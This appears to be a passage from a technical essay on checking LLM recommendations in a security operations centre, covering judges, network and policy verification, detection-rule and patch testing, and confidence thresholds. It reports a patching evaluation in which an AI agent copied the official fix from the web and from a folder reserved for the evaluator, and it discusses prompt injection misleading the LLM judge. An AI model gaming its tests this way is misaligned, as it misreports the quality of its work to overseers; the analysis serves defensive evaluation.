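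The judge can still do harm by rejecting an action. An attacker who can influence it may get it to reject isolating a laptop he controls, which gives him more time. In a SOC, a rejection should therefore send the action to a person instead of cancelling it. For a recommendation to close an alert, the cautious choice is to keep the alert open.

*CyberLLM* argues that a separate judge stays reliable even if an injection has already misled the other models. That holds only if the judge reads clean text, but its prompt includes a context field that could contain the attacker's text. The researchers measured how well the system found flaws in vehicle software but not how well the guard stopped bad actions, so the safety benefit is supported only by reasoning about the design.

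However, after a refused or failed response, the system raises the severity of its response by at least one level and plans again. This may be sensible in a vehicle under attack, but in a SOC, refusing a proposal to block an address could lead the system to propose isolating the whole machine. The fixed rules would still check the new proposal, but they may allow it, as they would allow isolating the payroll server on the last day of the month. A judge given the date and the server's job could flag a problem that the gate's rules don't cover.

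## How are recommended changes to configurations, detection rules and code checked?

A policy gate can check a recommendation to isolate a machine by comparing a few fields with the company's records, because isolation is a single action on a single target. A model may also recommend something longer, such as a set of firewall rules, an access policy, a SIEM detection rule or a patch. The gate can confirm that the model is allowed to propose a patch for the payroll program, but not that the patch closes the security hole. Somebody has to test the content as well. Unlike an isolation, these changes can be tested before they reach a live system.

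### Network and firewall changes

Suppose malware on the payroll server is sending files to an unknown outside address over port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. The model recommends a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing connections on port 443 from the server network. The rule would stop the theft, but it would also cut off the EDR software on every server in that network, because the software reports to its maker's cloud service over the same port. The SOC could then no longer monitor or isolate those servers.

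A network verifier can find this problem before anyone installs the rule. It reads the configuration files of the company's firewalls and routers and builds a model of how they treat each packet, the unit in which networks carry data. In the older version of the internet protocol, a packet's two addresses, two port numbers and protocol number take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. The verifier can't try them one by one, so it works with sets, such as all packets from the server network to port 443. It follows each set from device to device and removes the packets that each firewall blocks. What remains is R, the set of packets that can get through. If N is the set that must get through and F the set that must not, the change passes when

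N ⊆ R and F ∩ R = ∅.

The table shows this applied to the model's proposal and to a corrected one that first allows traffic to the EDR service and then blocks the rest of port 443.

| Traffic from the server network | Requirement | Now | Block port 443 | Allow EDR service, then block port 443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To unknown addresses, port 443 | Blocked | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| To the EDR service, port 443 | Open | Open | Blocked | Open |
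| To the SIEM's log collector, port 6514 | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The order of the two new rules matters because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. If the rules were reversed, such a firewall would block the EDR traffic before reaching the exception. Agent-Lock's reachability check would not detect the difference, since it removes whole machines or connections from its map and does not account for ports.

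Network verification predates LLMs. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) cites VeriFlow, a 2013 system that checks network-wide requirements in real time, and Hoyan, a verifier for Alibaba's global network.

A verifier checks every packet in its model, but only against the requirements that somebody wrote down. Suppose the payroll server also sends salary payments to the bank over port 443, and nobody listed that connection. The corrected change would pass verification and block the payments. Comparing R before and after the change helps, because the verifier can then list all traffic that the change would newly block. However, that list contains every outside address except the EDR service, and configuration files don't show which addresses the company uses. The SOC would have to look those up in the firewall's traffic logs.

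The verifier's model of the network can also differ from the real network, for example if a router interprets a setting in a way the verifier's programmers did not expect. An alternative is to try the change on a small working copy of the network. The verifier in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) sets up a test network, applies the language model's configuration, and reports whether chosen machines can reach each other. If they can't, the report goes into the next prompt and the language model tries again. This tests the configuration in operation, but only covers connections between the chosen machines. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) adds that simulation needs a lot of computing power and lacks the formal guarantees of static verification, which analyses the configuration without running it.

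Recommended changes need checking because a model that explains a fault correctly may still propose a bad repair. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty networks and used formal verification to check their repairs. The models showed potential at diagnosing faults but struggled to produce correct and safe changes reliably.

The request may also be ambiguous. "Block the payroll server's web traffic" could mean traffic on port 443 alone or on port 80 as well, and in one direction or both. A verifier can prove that a change meets one of these readings, but only the person who asked knows which one they meant. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), a paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that using a language model to write configurations requires resolving such ambiguity.

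### Access policies

An access policy sets what each account may do. Suppose someone has misused the account that makes backups, and the model recommends replacing the rule for that account's access to the payroll files.

```
old:  permit if account is backup and network is internal
new:  permit if account is backup and hour is between 1 and 5
```

The model has dropped the condition on the network, though the new rule looks stricter because it limits access to the hours when backups run.

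An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution, can find this mistake. Software first translates both policies into formulas. The solver then searches for a request that satisfies

new(request) and not old(request).

In this example, the solver finds a request that only the new policy permits, in which the backup account reads payroll files from outside the company at two in the morning. If the model restores the network condition and keeps the limit on hours, the formula has no solution, which proves that the new policy permits nothing the old one did not. Swapping the two policies in the formula shows what the change takes away. Here the solver would find a request from inside the company at two in the afternoon, which matters if somebody has to restore a payroll file during working hours.

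AWS has such a tool, Zelkova, for its own access policies, according to *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025). *AutoCedar* (2026) uses the formal analysis of Cedar rules described earlier. Ordinary tests could miss the mistake. The tests for the backup account might well include an outside request at noon, which both policies deny, but none at two in the morning.

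Comparing a policy with its predecessor is less useful when the change is meant to grant new access. During an incident, outside investigators may need access they have never had, so the solver will always find a new permission. The SOC can instead write a ceiling, a policy that permits the most anyone should be able to do in such an emergency, and have the solver check that the new policy permits nothing beyond it. *AutoCedar* similarly expresses many requirements as Cedar policies. It derives them from reviewed material and finalizes them before the model writes anything, so the model can't change the requirements to fit its answer.

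The proof covers only the policy's conditions, not the facts behind them. If the old policy allowed too much, a new one that permits exactly the same requests will still pass. An attacker who has the backup account's password and access to the company's internal network will also satisfy both conditions during the permitted hours.

### Detection rules

A detection rule describes a pattern in log records that should raise an alert. Many security teams write these rules in Sigma, a format that isn't tied to any one SIEM. As *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) explains, a Sigma rule can't run by itself, so software must first convert it into the SIEM's own query language. A plain Sigma rule also checks each record separately and can't count across records, so it could not express "contacted 340 machines in ten minutes", the behaviour that made the login server suspicious.

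The simplest check is whether a rule converts successfully, but this establishes very little. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) compared rules written by several models and found that many were valid in form but differed considerably in detection logic, completeness and selectivity. An LLM judge scored these three qualities. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) separately counts the rules that convert and the rules whose logic matches a reference rule.

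A more informative test is to run the rule on recorded attacks and on weeks of ordinary activity. Suppose the SOC is testing a rule for PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool that both administrators and attackers use. Attackers often encode their commands to disguise them. The SOC has records of 40 attacks, shows the model 20 of them, and keeps the other 20 for the test. It also has 30 days of ordinary logs. The table gives invented results for three versions of the rule.

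| Version | Attacks shown to the model | Attacks held back | False alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any encoded command | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 2,400 |
| Encoded command started by an Office program | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 6 |
| Any encoded command, unless the software-update tool started it | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 90 |

The first version raises 80 false alarms a day, which would take an analyst almost seven hours at five minutes each. The second is quiet, but it misses 8 of the 20 attacks the model had not seen. The third takes 15 minutes a day and catches nearly as many attacks as the first, so most teams would probably choose it. With only 20 attacks, though, the 95% confidence interval for catching 17 runs from 62% to 97%. As with error-free tests, even a rule with no false alarms in 30 days could still produce up to about three a month. One month of logs also may not include scripts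 that run only at the end of the year.

The exception in the third version also creates a gap, because the rule will ignore an attacker who takes over the software-update tool. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined collections of Sigma rules and found that exceptions added to silence false alarms accumulate and persist. The SOC should therefore repeat the attack tests whenever someone adds an exception.

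Testing a rule on attacks that were not used to write it matters because a rule can fit its examples too closely. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) describes a system for Suricata, an open-source program that watches network traffic. A language model writes a specification of the attack, and ordinary software turns it into a rule. These rules detected 81.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms on the harmless traffic. In two other systems, the model wrote the rules directly. Their rules detected 72.7% and 69.5% of attacks, with false-alarm rates of 5.3% and 0.5%. But the researchers measured detection on the same attack recordings the systems had used to build their rules, so the detection rates are probably too high for all three.

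The test also has to run in the SIEM that will use the rule. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tested rules for detecting attacks on LLMs with 50 prompts that had not been used to write them. A first set of rules, based only on keywords, caught none. An improved set caught 30 in the researchers' test program but only 15 in a real SIEM, because the conversion to SIEM rules mishandled a symbol that marks the edge of a word.

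Rules written by people have weaknesses too. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared human-written rules from the company Sublime Security with rules that its AI system wrote from a single example. The AI's rules caught fewer malicious messages but raised far fewer false alarms, and both kinds were about equally brittle. Testing rules on recorded attacks can reveal this brittleness only if the recordings include variants, such as the same command spelled differently.

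### Patches

A patch changes a program's code to remove a flaw. Automated checks usually confirm that the patched program still compiles, that an exploit that demonstrated the flaw no longer works, and that the tests developers wrote before the patch still pass.

These checks reject many bad patches. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, analysed 319 patches that LLMs wrote for 64 flaws in Java programs. Only 24.8% passed all three parts, and 51.4% failed both the exploit test and the functional tests.

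DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the largest trial of automated patching. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead counts 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

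*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that, in addition to the automated checks, the organisers examined the submitted patches by hand after the contest to see whether each one repaired the flaw properly. They found that 83.8% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were correct, as were 79.2% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two simpler tools, Claude Code and a minimal patching program called MultiRetrieval, on the planted flaws. Both used models from 2025. The researchers gave the tools the exploit and the crash report, ran the automated checks, and had two experts read the patches that passed. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, and the experts found semantic errors in 20 of those cases (38%). MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and the experts found semantic errors in 26 of those cases (46%).

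Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom. For example, a patch might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Other patches broke something that no test covered. One stopped a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder, but also rewrote harmless links inside the archive. Another produced wrong colours at the edges of images. A third removed a line that released memory, so the program would use more and more of it.

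The more accurate systems in the contest tended to test each patch against several exploits, have an LLM review it, or run a fuzzer afterwards. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs to try to make it crash. The team Shellphish's system fuzzed each patch for five minutes, and all its patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched may also explain this result.

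Newer models still have this problem. In October 2026, Le, Shi and Xing tested three models on 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects (*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*). They added a fourth check, the tests that developers had written when they fixed each bug. The models never saw these tests.

| Model | Exploit stopped | Older tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
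|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the exploit in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches (32.7%) failed the developers' new tests. Only 6 patches in total failed the older tests, so at most 6 of the 33 failed both. Therefore, between 28% and 33% of the patches that passed the three usual checks failed the new tests.

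A bug in the programming language PHP shows how this happens. The function `range()` makes a list of numbers between two limits, and it crashed when a program gave it a number and an empty list. One possible patch reports an error unless both limits are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it also rejects a number paired with text such as '0', which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test includes this case, so it catches the mistake.

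A patch like this one blocks the original exploit even if it fails the developers' test. The failure may only mean that the model chose a behaviour the developers did not want and had not described. That behaviour could still cause an outage for a company that runs the program, which is one reason to release even a tested patch in stages.

Le and colleagues also found that showing a model the test in advance improves its score on that test more than it improves the quality of its work. When Claude Sonnet 4.0 could read the exploit's source code for 62 bugs in the language Go, the share of exploits it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of its fixes that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. A SOC should therefore hide at least one exploit or test from the model. It also has to block the model's access to the answers, because in one run the agent searched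 the web and copied the official fix, and in another it found the fix in a folder meant only for the evaluation software.

After a patch closes one way to reach a flaw, attackers look for others. *P2Patch* (2026) automates this search and treats each accepted patch as a new target. Across 101 known flaws, its attacker got around an accepted patch in 41% of runs. The system then revised the patch to block the new attack. Coverage of attacks held back for the evaluation rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on one measure and from 0.42 to 0.63 on the other. Many attacks evidently remained possible, and the researchers describe the method as testing, not proof that a patch is complete. Testing cannot provide that proof because exploits, test suites and fuzzers try only particular inputs, and the flaw may remain reachable by a path that none of them takes (*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*,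 2026).

People write incomplete patches too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) mentions a fix for PyYAML, a widely used Python library, that still let attackers run their own code, so the developers had to publish a second fix. A survey of automated repair, also titled *SoK* (2025), cites research in which about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. These rates are not directly comparable with those for models because the studies used different flaws and standards.

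In the study by Le and colleagues, the developers' tests came from the official fixes. A SOC that wants to fix a flaw before the developers do will not have those tests, so someone who knows the program has to read the patch or write new tests.

### Policies translated into logic

The solver that compared the two access policies started from rules in a formal language. Most company policies are in English, and some products are designed to translate them into one. AWS sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares an LLM's answers with a customer's policy. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules.

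According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the product works in two steps. Several LLMs first translate the question and answer into logic, a step that "may contain errors". A solver then checks the translation against the policy's rules, and this step is exact. The product also translates those rules from a document such as a staff handbook.

An exact solver is not enough, because a model can make a small error when translating a policy into logic. Suppose a SOC's policy reads "The system may isolate a machine automatically only if there have been fewer than five isolations in the past hour." A model could translate this in two ways in the notation AWS uses, where `A => B` means "if A, then B".

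```
correct:   (=> automatic (< isolations 5))
reversed:  (=> (< isolations 5) automatic)
```

The reversed rule requires automatic isolation whenever there have been fewer than five isolations, and otherwise sets no limit. If there have been two, an automatic third is consistent with both rules, so testing this case would not reveal the reversal. If there have been 40, the correct rule forbids another automatic isolation, but the reversed rule allows it. The solver's reasoning is valid under either rule, but the reversed rule is not the SOC's policy.

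In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AWS, studied errors of this kind using 950 LLM translations. Of these, 260 were wrong but led the solver to the same result as a correct reference. They measured how well different checks could tell the two groups apart using AUROC, the chance that a check scores a correct translation above a wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

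| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The solver's result alone | 0.500 |
| Agreement among five translations | 0.863 |
| A model trained for this task | 0.961 |

The first figure follows from the test's design, since the result was the same for both groups. The second is more relevant to AWS's product, which bases its confidence score on the share of its translating models that agree. Customers can set a minimum, and the product reports the text as ambiguous when agreement falls below it. The comparison is approximate because the two systems count agreement differently, but it suggests that agreement is useful evidence with a substantial error rate, as expected if models tend to misread the same sentences.

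Another check translates the logic back into English, turns that English into logic again, and uses a solver to compare the two versions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this check on Texas traffic and wildlife laws with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the comparison had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed. But when Singh and colleagues tested back-translation on a smaller set of 488 translations, its AUROC was only 0.578. The comparison can miss a reversed rule, because the rule translates back into a reversed sentence, which then yields the same reversed rule. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also tested checks based on back-translation, and the best had an AUROC of 0.659 over all its candidates.

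AWS's own evidence is more favourable. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the product exceeded 99% soundness on data it was not trained on. Soundness means, roughly, that the checker does not approve text that violates the policy. No independent test of the product appears to be public.

Even a correct translation covers only what the policy has variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The product may return a result of "valid" if no variable records whether the note is fake. AWS also warns that the product does not protect against prompt injection. The product reports findings but does not block anything, so the customer's own software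 has to stop the action.

A SOC can avoid part of this problem by having its model fill in a typed form instead of describing an action in English. The form's fields already hold the values that the rules refer to, so no LLM has to interpret each request. The policy still has to be translated, but only once, and people can review the result. AWS makes that review easier by linking each extracted rule to the sentences it came from.

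Human review is not enough, however. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in one collection of mathematics problems and 38.5% in another. A SOC could therefore have two people formalise the policy separately, then use a solver to search for a request on which their versions disagree. For the rule above, the solver might return a request for an automatic isolation after 40 others in the same hour, and the policy's owner could immediately say whether that should be allowed.

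## How confident must the model be before an action runs without review?

The policy gate in the earlier examples lets the model isolate an employee's laptop regardless of how confident the model is that there is an attack. Many systems therefore run an action immediately only if the model's confidence is above a set threshold, and otherwise send the case to an analyst. Different actions need different thresholds, because wrongly isolating a laptop interrupts one employee's work, while wrongly isolating the login server can stop work across the whole company.

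### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, M the cost of missing an attack and r the cost of a review. Assume at first that the reviewer is always right and answers before an attack can spread. The average cost of each choice is then

- dismiss the alert: pM
- act without review: (1 − p)F
- send the case to a reviewer: r

Dismissing has a lower expected loss than a review when p is below r/M, and acting does when p is above 1 − r/F. The range between the two thresholds is the review band.

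Wrongly isolating a laptop might cost $200 in lost working time (F), missing an attack that spreads from it might cost $20,000 (M), and an analyst's review might cost $50 (r). The SOC should then dismiss the alert without review if the probability of an attack is below 50/20,000 = 0.0025, and isolate the laptop without review if the probability is above 1 − 50/200 = 0.75.

For the login server, F and M might both be $1,000,000. If a review still costs $50, the SOC should let the action run without review only when the model's confidence is above 0.99995. By the 3/n rule for error-free tests, a tester would need about 60,000 independent cases at that confidence, all correct, to show that the model is right that often. A company with a few domain controllers will never collect that many alerts about them.

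Choosing a milder action can help more than improving the model. Suppose the SOC used Microsoft's narrower containment, which keeps the login service running, and each mistaken use cost $10,000. The confidence threshold would fall to 0.995, which about 600 error-free cases could support.

The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a version in which both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and a rejected case has a loss of c, so the thresholds are c and 1 − c. The decision depends only on which side of each threshold p falls. If c is 0.2, p values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. For the laptop, the estimate therefore has to be accurate mainly around 0.0025 and 0.75.

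Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer errs in one case in ten, whether or not the attack is real. With e as the error rate, a review now costs r + e(pM + (1 − p)F) on average, and the thresholds become

dismiss below (r + eF) / ((1 − e)M + eF)

act above ((1 − e)F − r) / ((1 − e)F + eM).

| Target and reviewer | Dismiss below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, reviewer always right | 0.0025 | 0.75 |
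| Laptop, reviewer wrong one time in ten | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Login server, reviewer always right | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| Login server, reviewer wrong one time in ten | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The laptop's review band almost disappears if the reviewer overlooks one real attack in ten. At p = 0.3, isolating the laptop costs $140 on average, while a review costs $664, including $600 from missed attacks. Delay also narrows the band. If a real attack does $1,000 of damage before a reliable reviewer responds, the upper threshold drops from 0.75 to about 0.13. A slow or fallible review can therefore cost more than an isolation that the SOC can reverse.

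The last row's 0.90 threshold for isolating the login server without review assumes that the reviewer's error rate is fixed, but the company can pay to lower it. When both mistakes cost the same, the formula selects whichever of the model and the reviewer errs less often, so 0.90 may not be enough once the reviewer is more accurate. At p = 0.5, cutting the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 1% saves $90,000 per case, enough to pay for a second analyst and a call to the server's administrator.

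### Where the probability comes from

These thresholds depend on an accurate estimate of p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A SOC can ask instead for calibration, which means that stated confidence matches observed frequency. If a model is calibrated, nine in ten of the cases it gives 90% are correct. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) warns that without calibration, thresholds based on cost may not match the actual risk. If laptop alerts rated 0.75 are real only 40% of the time, each automatic isolation costs $120 on average, more than twice the price of a review.

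The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and a "benign" verdict at 0.7 or more closes the alert. The threshold rises to 0.9 when the model runs behind the study's "harness". If the model were calibrated, an alert closed at exactly 0.7 would have a 30% chance of not being benign, which is 120 times the laptop's limit of 0.0025. At 0.9, the chance would be 10%, still 40 times the limit.

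Tsegai and colleagues instead defined the confidence score in words. In the prompt, they instruct their judging agent to give 0.8 or higher only when the evidence directly supports its verdict. That may discourage careless answers, but the score then describes the kind of evidence behind a verdict, so the SOC still has to count how often such verdicts are right.

Two studies found language models overconfident on security tasks. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models on 350 threat reports and found them also inconsistent. Giving the models examples or further training only partly helped. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) considers a developer who accepts only code with a confidence of at least 0.8, expecting about 80% of it to be correct, but the share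 that was secure was far lower.

The code study's measures include expected calibration error. This measure groups answers into ten equal ranges of confidence and finds the gap in each range between average confidence and the share of answers that are correct. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more answers. If 100 answers in a range have an average confidence of 0.95 and 70 are correct, the gap is 0.25. However, a low average gap is little help in judging the laptop's lower threshold, because the lowest range, 0 to 0.1, includes both alerts the SOC should dismiss and many it should not.

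Newer models differ widely in how accurate their stated probabilities are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them about security. It used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

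Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. A score in that range doesn't prove poor calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. For example, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. But no calibrated model can average above 0.25, and Flash-Lite did, so its stated confidence levels were misleading. Nearly all of them were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

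A model's stated confidence can also fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, answers given with higher confidence were either no more likely to be correct or less likely to be. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a confidence score mostly reflected which model had produced it. A SOC that switches models would therefore have to set new thresholds. The study cites research that attributes overconfidence to training methods that reward preferred answers, and *Position* (2026) also notes that calibration can get worse after such training.

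A second source of confidence estimates is the probability the model assigns to the words of its verdict. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, and that a measure based on token probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better. *UncertaintyZoo* (2025) tested 29 ways to estimate confidence when finding flaws in code, using two older models, CodeBERT and ChatGLM3, and those based on token probabilities worked best. Many commercial providers do not reveal these probabilities. The probabilities can also mislead, because a model that has just written a paragraph arguing for "malicious" will usually give that word a probability near 1.

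Any model's confidence can be estimated from how often its answers agree over repeated runs. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that sample several answers and treat the variation among them as a substitute for confidence. If seven runs in ten return "malicious", the estimated confidence is 0.7. Ten runs are far too few for the laptop's lower threshold, since ten identical verdicts are compatible with a model that would return a different verdict in up to 26% of runs. More runs would not expose a mistake that the model repeats every time.

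*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* uses a different kind of consistency, comparing each proposed action with the system's constraints and with predictions of what would happen next. If consistency falls below a threshold, the planner sets the action aside and collects outside evidence, for example by testing the action in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system. The researchers prove that adjusting the threshold controls the risk of acting on a hallucination.

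### Learning from past outcomes

The fourth method fits a separate model to cases whose outcomes are known. In its simplest form, it corrects the original model's confidence scores. If 70% of past alerts rated 0.9 were real, the method lowers a new 0.9 rating to 0.7. *ConfTriage* (2026) applied a smooth version of this correction, called Platt scaling, to a model that assessed lung growths. Calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.042, and the share of cases the model could decide without a specialist rose from 65% to 77%.

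A fitted model can also use several signals at once. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on past questions and existing uncertainty scores, and the classifiers consistently improved on those scores. The best type of classifier depended on the task, so a SOC would have to compare several on its own alerts.

The largest live example does not use an LLM. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos that predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert. The system bases its prediction mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, and closes the alert if the predicted probability is below a threshold. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It wrongly closed 1.36% of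 the alerts that deserved an investigation. For all but two of those wrongly closed alerts, another alert about the same event still reached an analyst.

In a six-month dataset from the same service, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the live alerts were similar, roughly 0.3% of the closed ones were mistakes, close to the laptop's limit of 0.25%. This is an average, so the alerts just below the threshold were probably riskier. Sophos set the threshold according to how many missed alerts it considered acceptable. The figures come from the company's own researchers. The system learns from analysts' labels, and mislabelled alerts caused both of the events it missed completely.

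### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits errors without requiring calibrated probabilities. Suppose a SOC has 19 past alerts with known correct verdicts. It scores each alert as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct verdict, so a higher score means a worse prediction. To limit errors to 10%, it sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest, say 0.65.

For a new alert, the system keeps every verdict to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.35 (a score of 0.65 or less). If the model gives "attack" 0.80 and "harmless" 0.20, only "attack" remains and the system may act. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, both remain and the alert goes to an analyst.

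The guarantee depends on the new alert resembling the old ones. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The method excludes the correct verdict only if that score is in one of the top two places, which happens at most 10% of the time. In general, with n past cases and an error limit of α, the SOC takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

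Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, tested this on alerts from three public collections of network attacks. Six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters assigned each attack to one of four techniques, such as port scanning. Li tested each model on each collection at four error limits, which gave 72 settings. In 65 of them, the share of attacks that received a wrong automatic label stayed within the limit on all five random splits of the data. The guarantee holds on average, not for every split, so the other seven settings don't contradict it. All the alerts were real attacks, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could recognise false alarms.

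Li's main criticism is that the limit is on errors as a share of all cases, including those sent to a person, so a system that never acts always satisfies it. On one collection, with a limit of 5%, Gemma-2 9B labelled 6.3% of attacks correctly and 3.6% wrongly and left the rest to a person. It met the limit although more than a third of its automatic labels were wrong. On the same collection, Llama-3 8B labelled 95.9% correctly and 0.1% wrongly.

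Li's remedy is to also require the system to decide a minimum share of cases automatically. If a system acts on at least half of all cases and errs on at most 5% of all cases, at most 10% of its automatic decisions are wrong. At those settings, 16 of the 18 pairs of model and collection qualified. In the one pair for which Li reports a detailed comparison, an ordinary threshold tuned on the same past cases labelled at least as many attacks correctly, but it lacked conformal prediction's guarantee.

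When attacks are rare, a tool can also keep its overall error rate low by closing every alert. The SOC can prevent this by calibrating attacks and harmless alerts separately, as *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) does for harmful and harmless programs. Limiting missed attacks to 1 in 400 then requires at least 399 past attacks. With fewer, the required cutoff lies beyond the end of the ranked list of past attacks' scores, so the method can never rule out an attack.

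### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that old and new cases could swap places without changing the statistics. Attackers have a reason to break this assumption. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, model an attacker who knows how the defender ranks alerts and chooses the best attack against that ranking. If a tool misses 10% of past attacks, such an attacker finds out which 10% and repeats them, so the tool may miss close to 100% of his attacks.

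Ordinary change has the same effect more slowly. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the statistical properties of data over time. The change can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and abrupt drift is the easiest to detect. A merger that adds thousands of unfamiliar machines overnight might cause abrupt drift, while employees moving to a new file-sharing service over months might cause gradual drift.

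In the study of Windows malware, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to 72.16 out of 100 on packed malware, whose makers compress or encrypt the code. The study then used conformal scores, which measure the share of past cases that looked at least as unusual as the new one, and rejected the verdict if that share was too small. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites two earlier systems, Transcend and Transcendent, that also withhold low-confidence verdicts when the data drifts. Such checks can catch a program unlike anything in the records, but probably not an attacker who imitates an administrator's normal work.

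A threshold can also become wrong even if the model doesn't change. If the share of real attacks among alerts falls from 1% to 0.1%, an alert that had a 0.75 probability of being a real attack now has a probability of only about 0.23. The right threshold also changes with the timing of an action or review. Isolating the payroll server is much more disruptive on the last day of the month, and a review takes up more of the team's capacity at night, when one analyst is on duty.

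A SOC can detect some of this drift only if people keep seeing cases that the tool would have handled alone. Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, spread evenly across alert categories so that rare kinds appear. It uses the sample to measure the error rate and to provide fresh training data. Sophos also removes automatically closed alerts from the training data so that the model does not learn from its own decisions.

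### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for whether a person would do better on a given case or has time to review it. If 5% of 10,000 daily alerts are sent for review and each takes five minutes, the reviews take almost 42 hours of work a day. *RADAMS* (2021), a paper on attacks that overload analysts with alerts, notes that even after earlier efforts to reduce alerts, there are more than operators can inspect.

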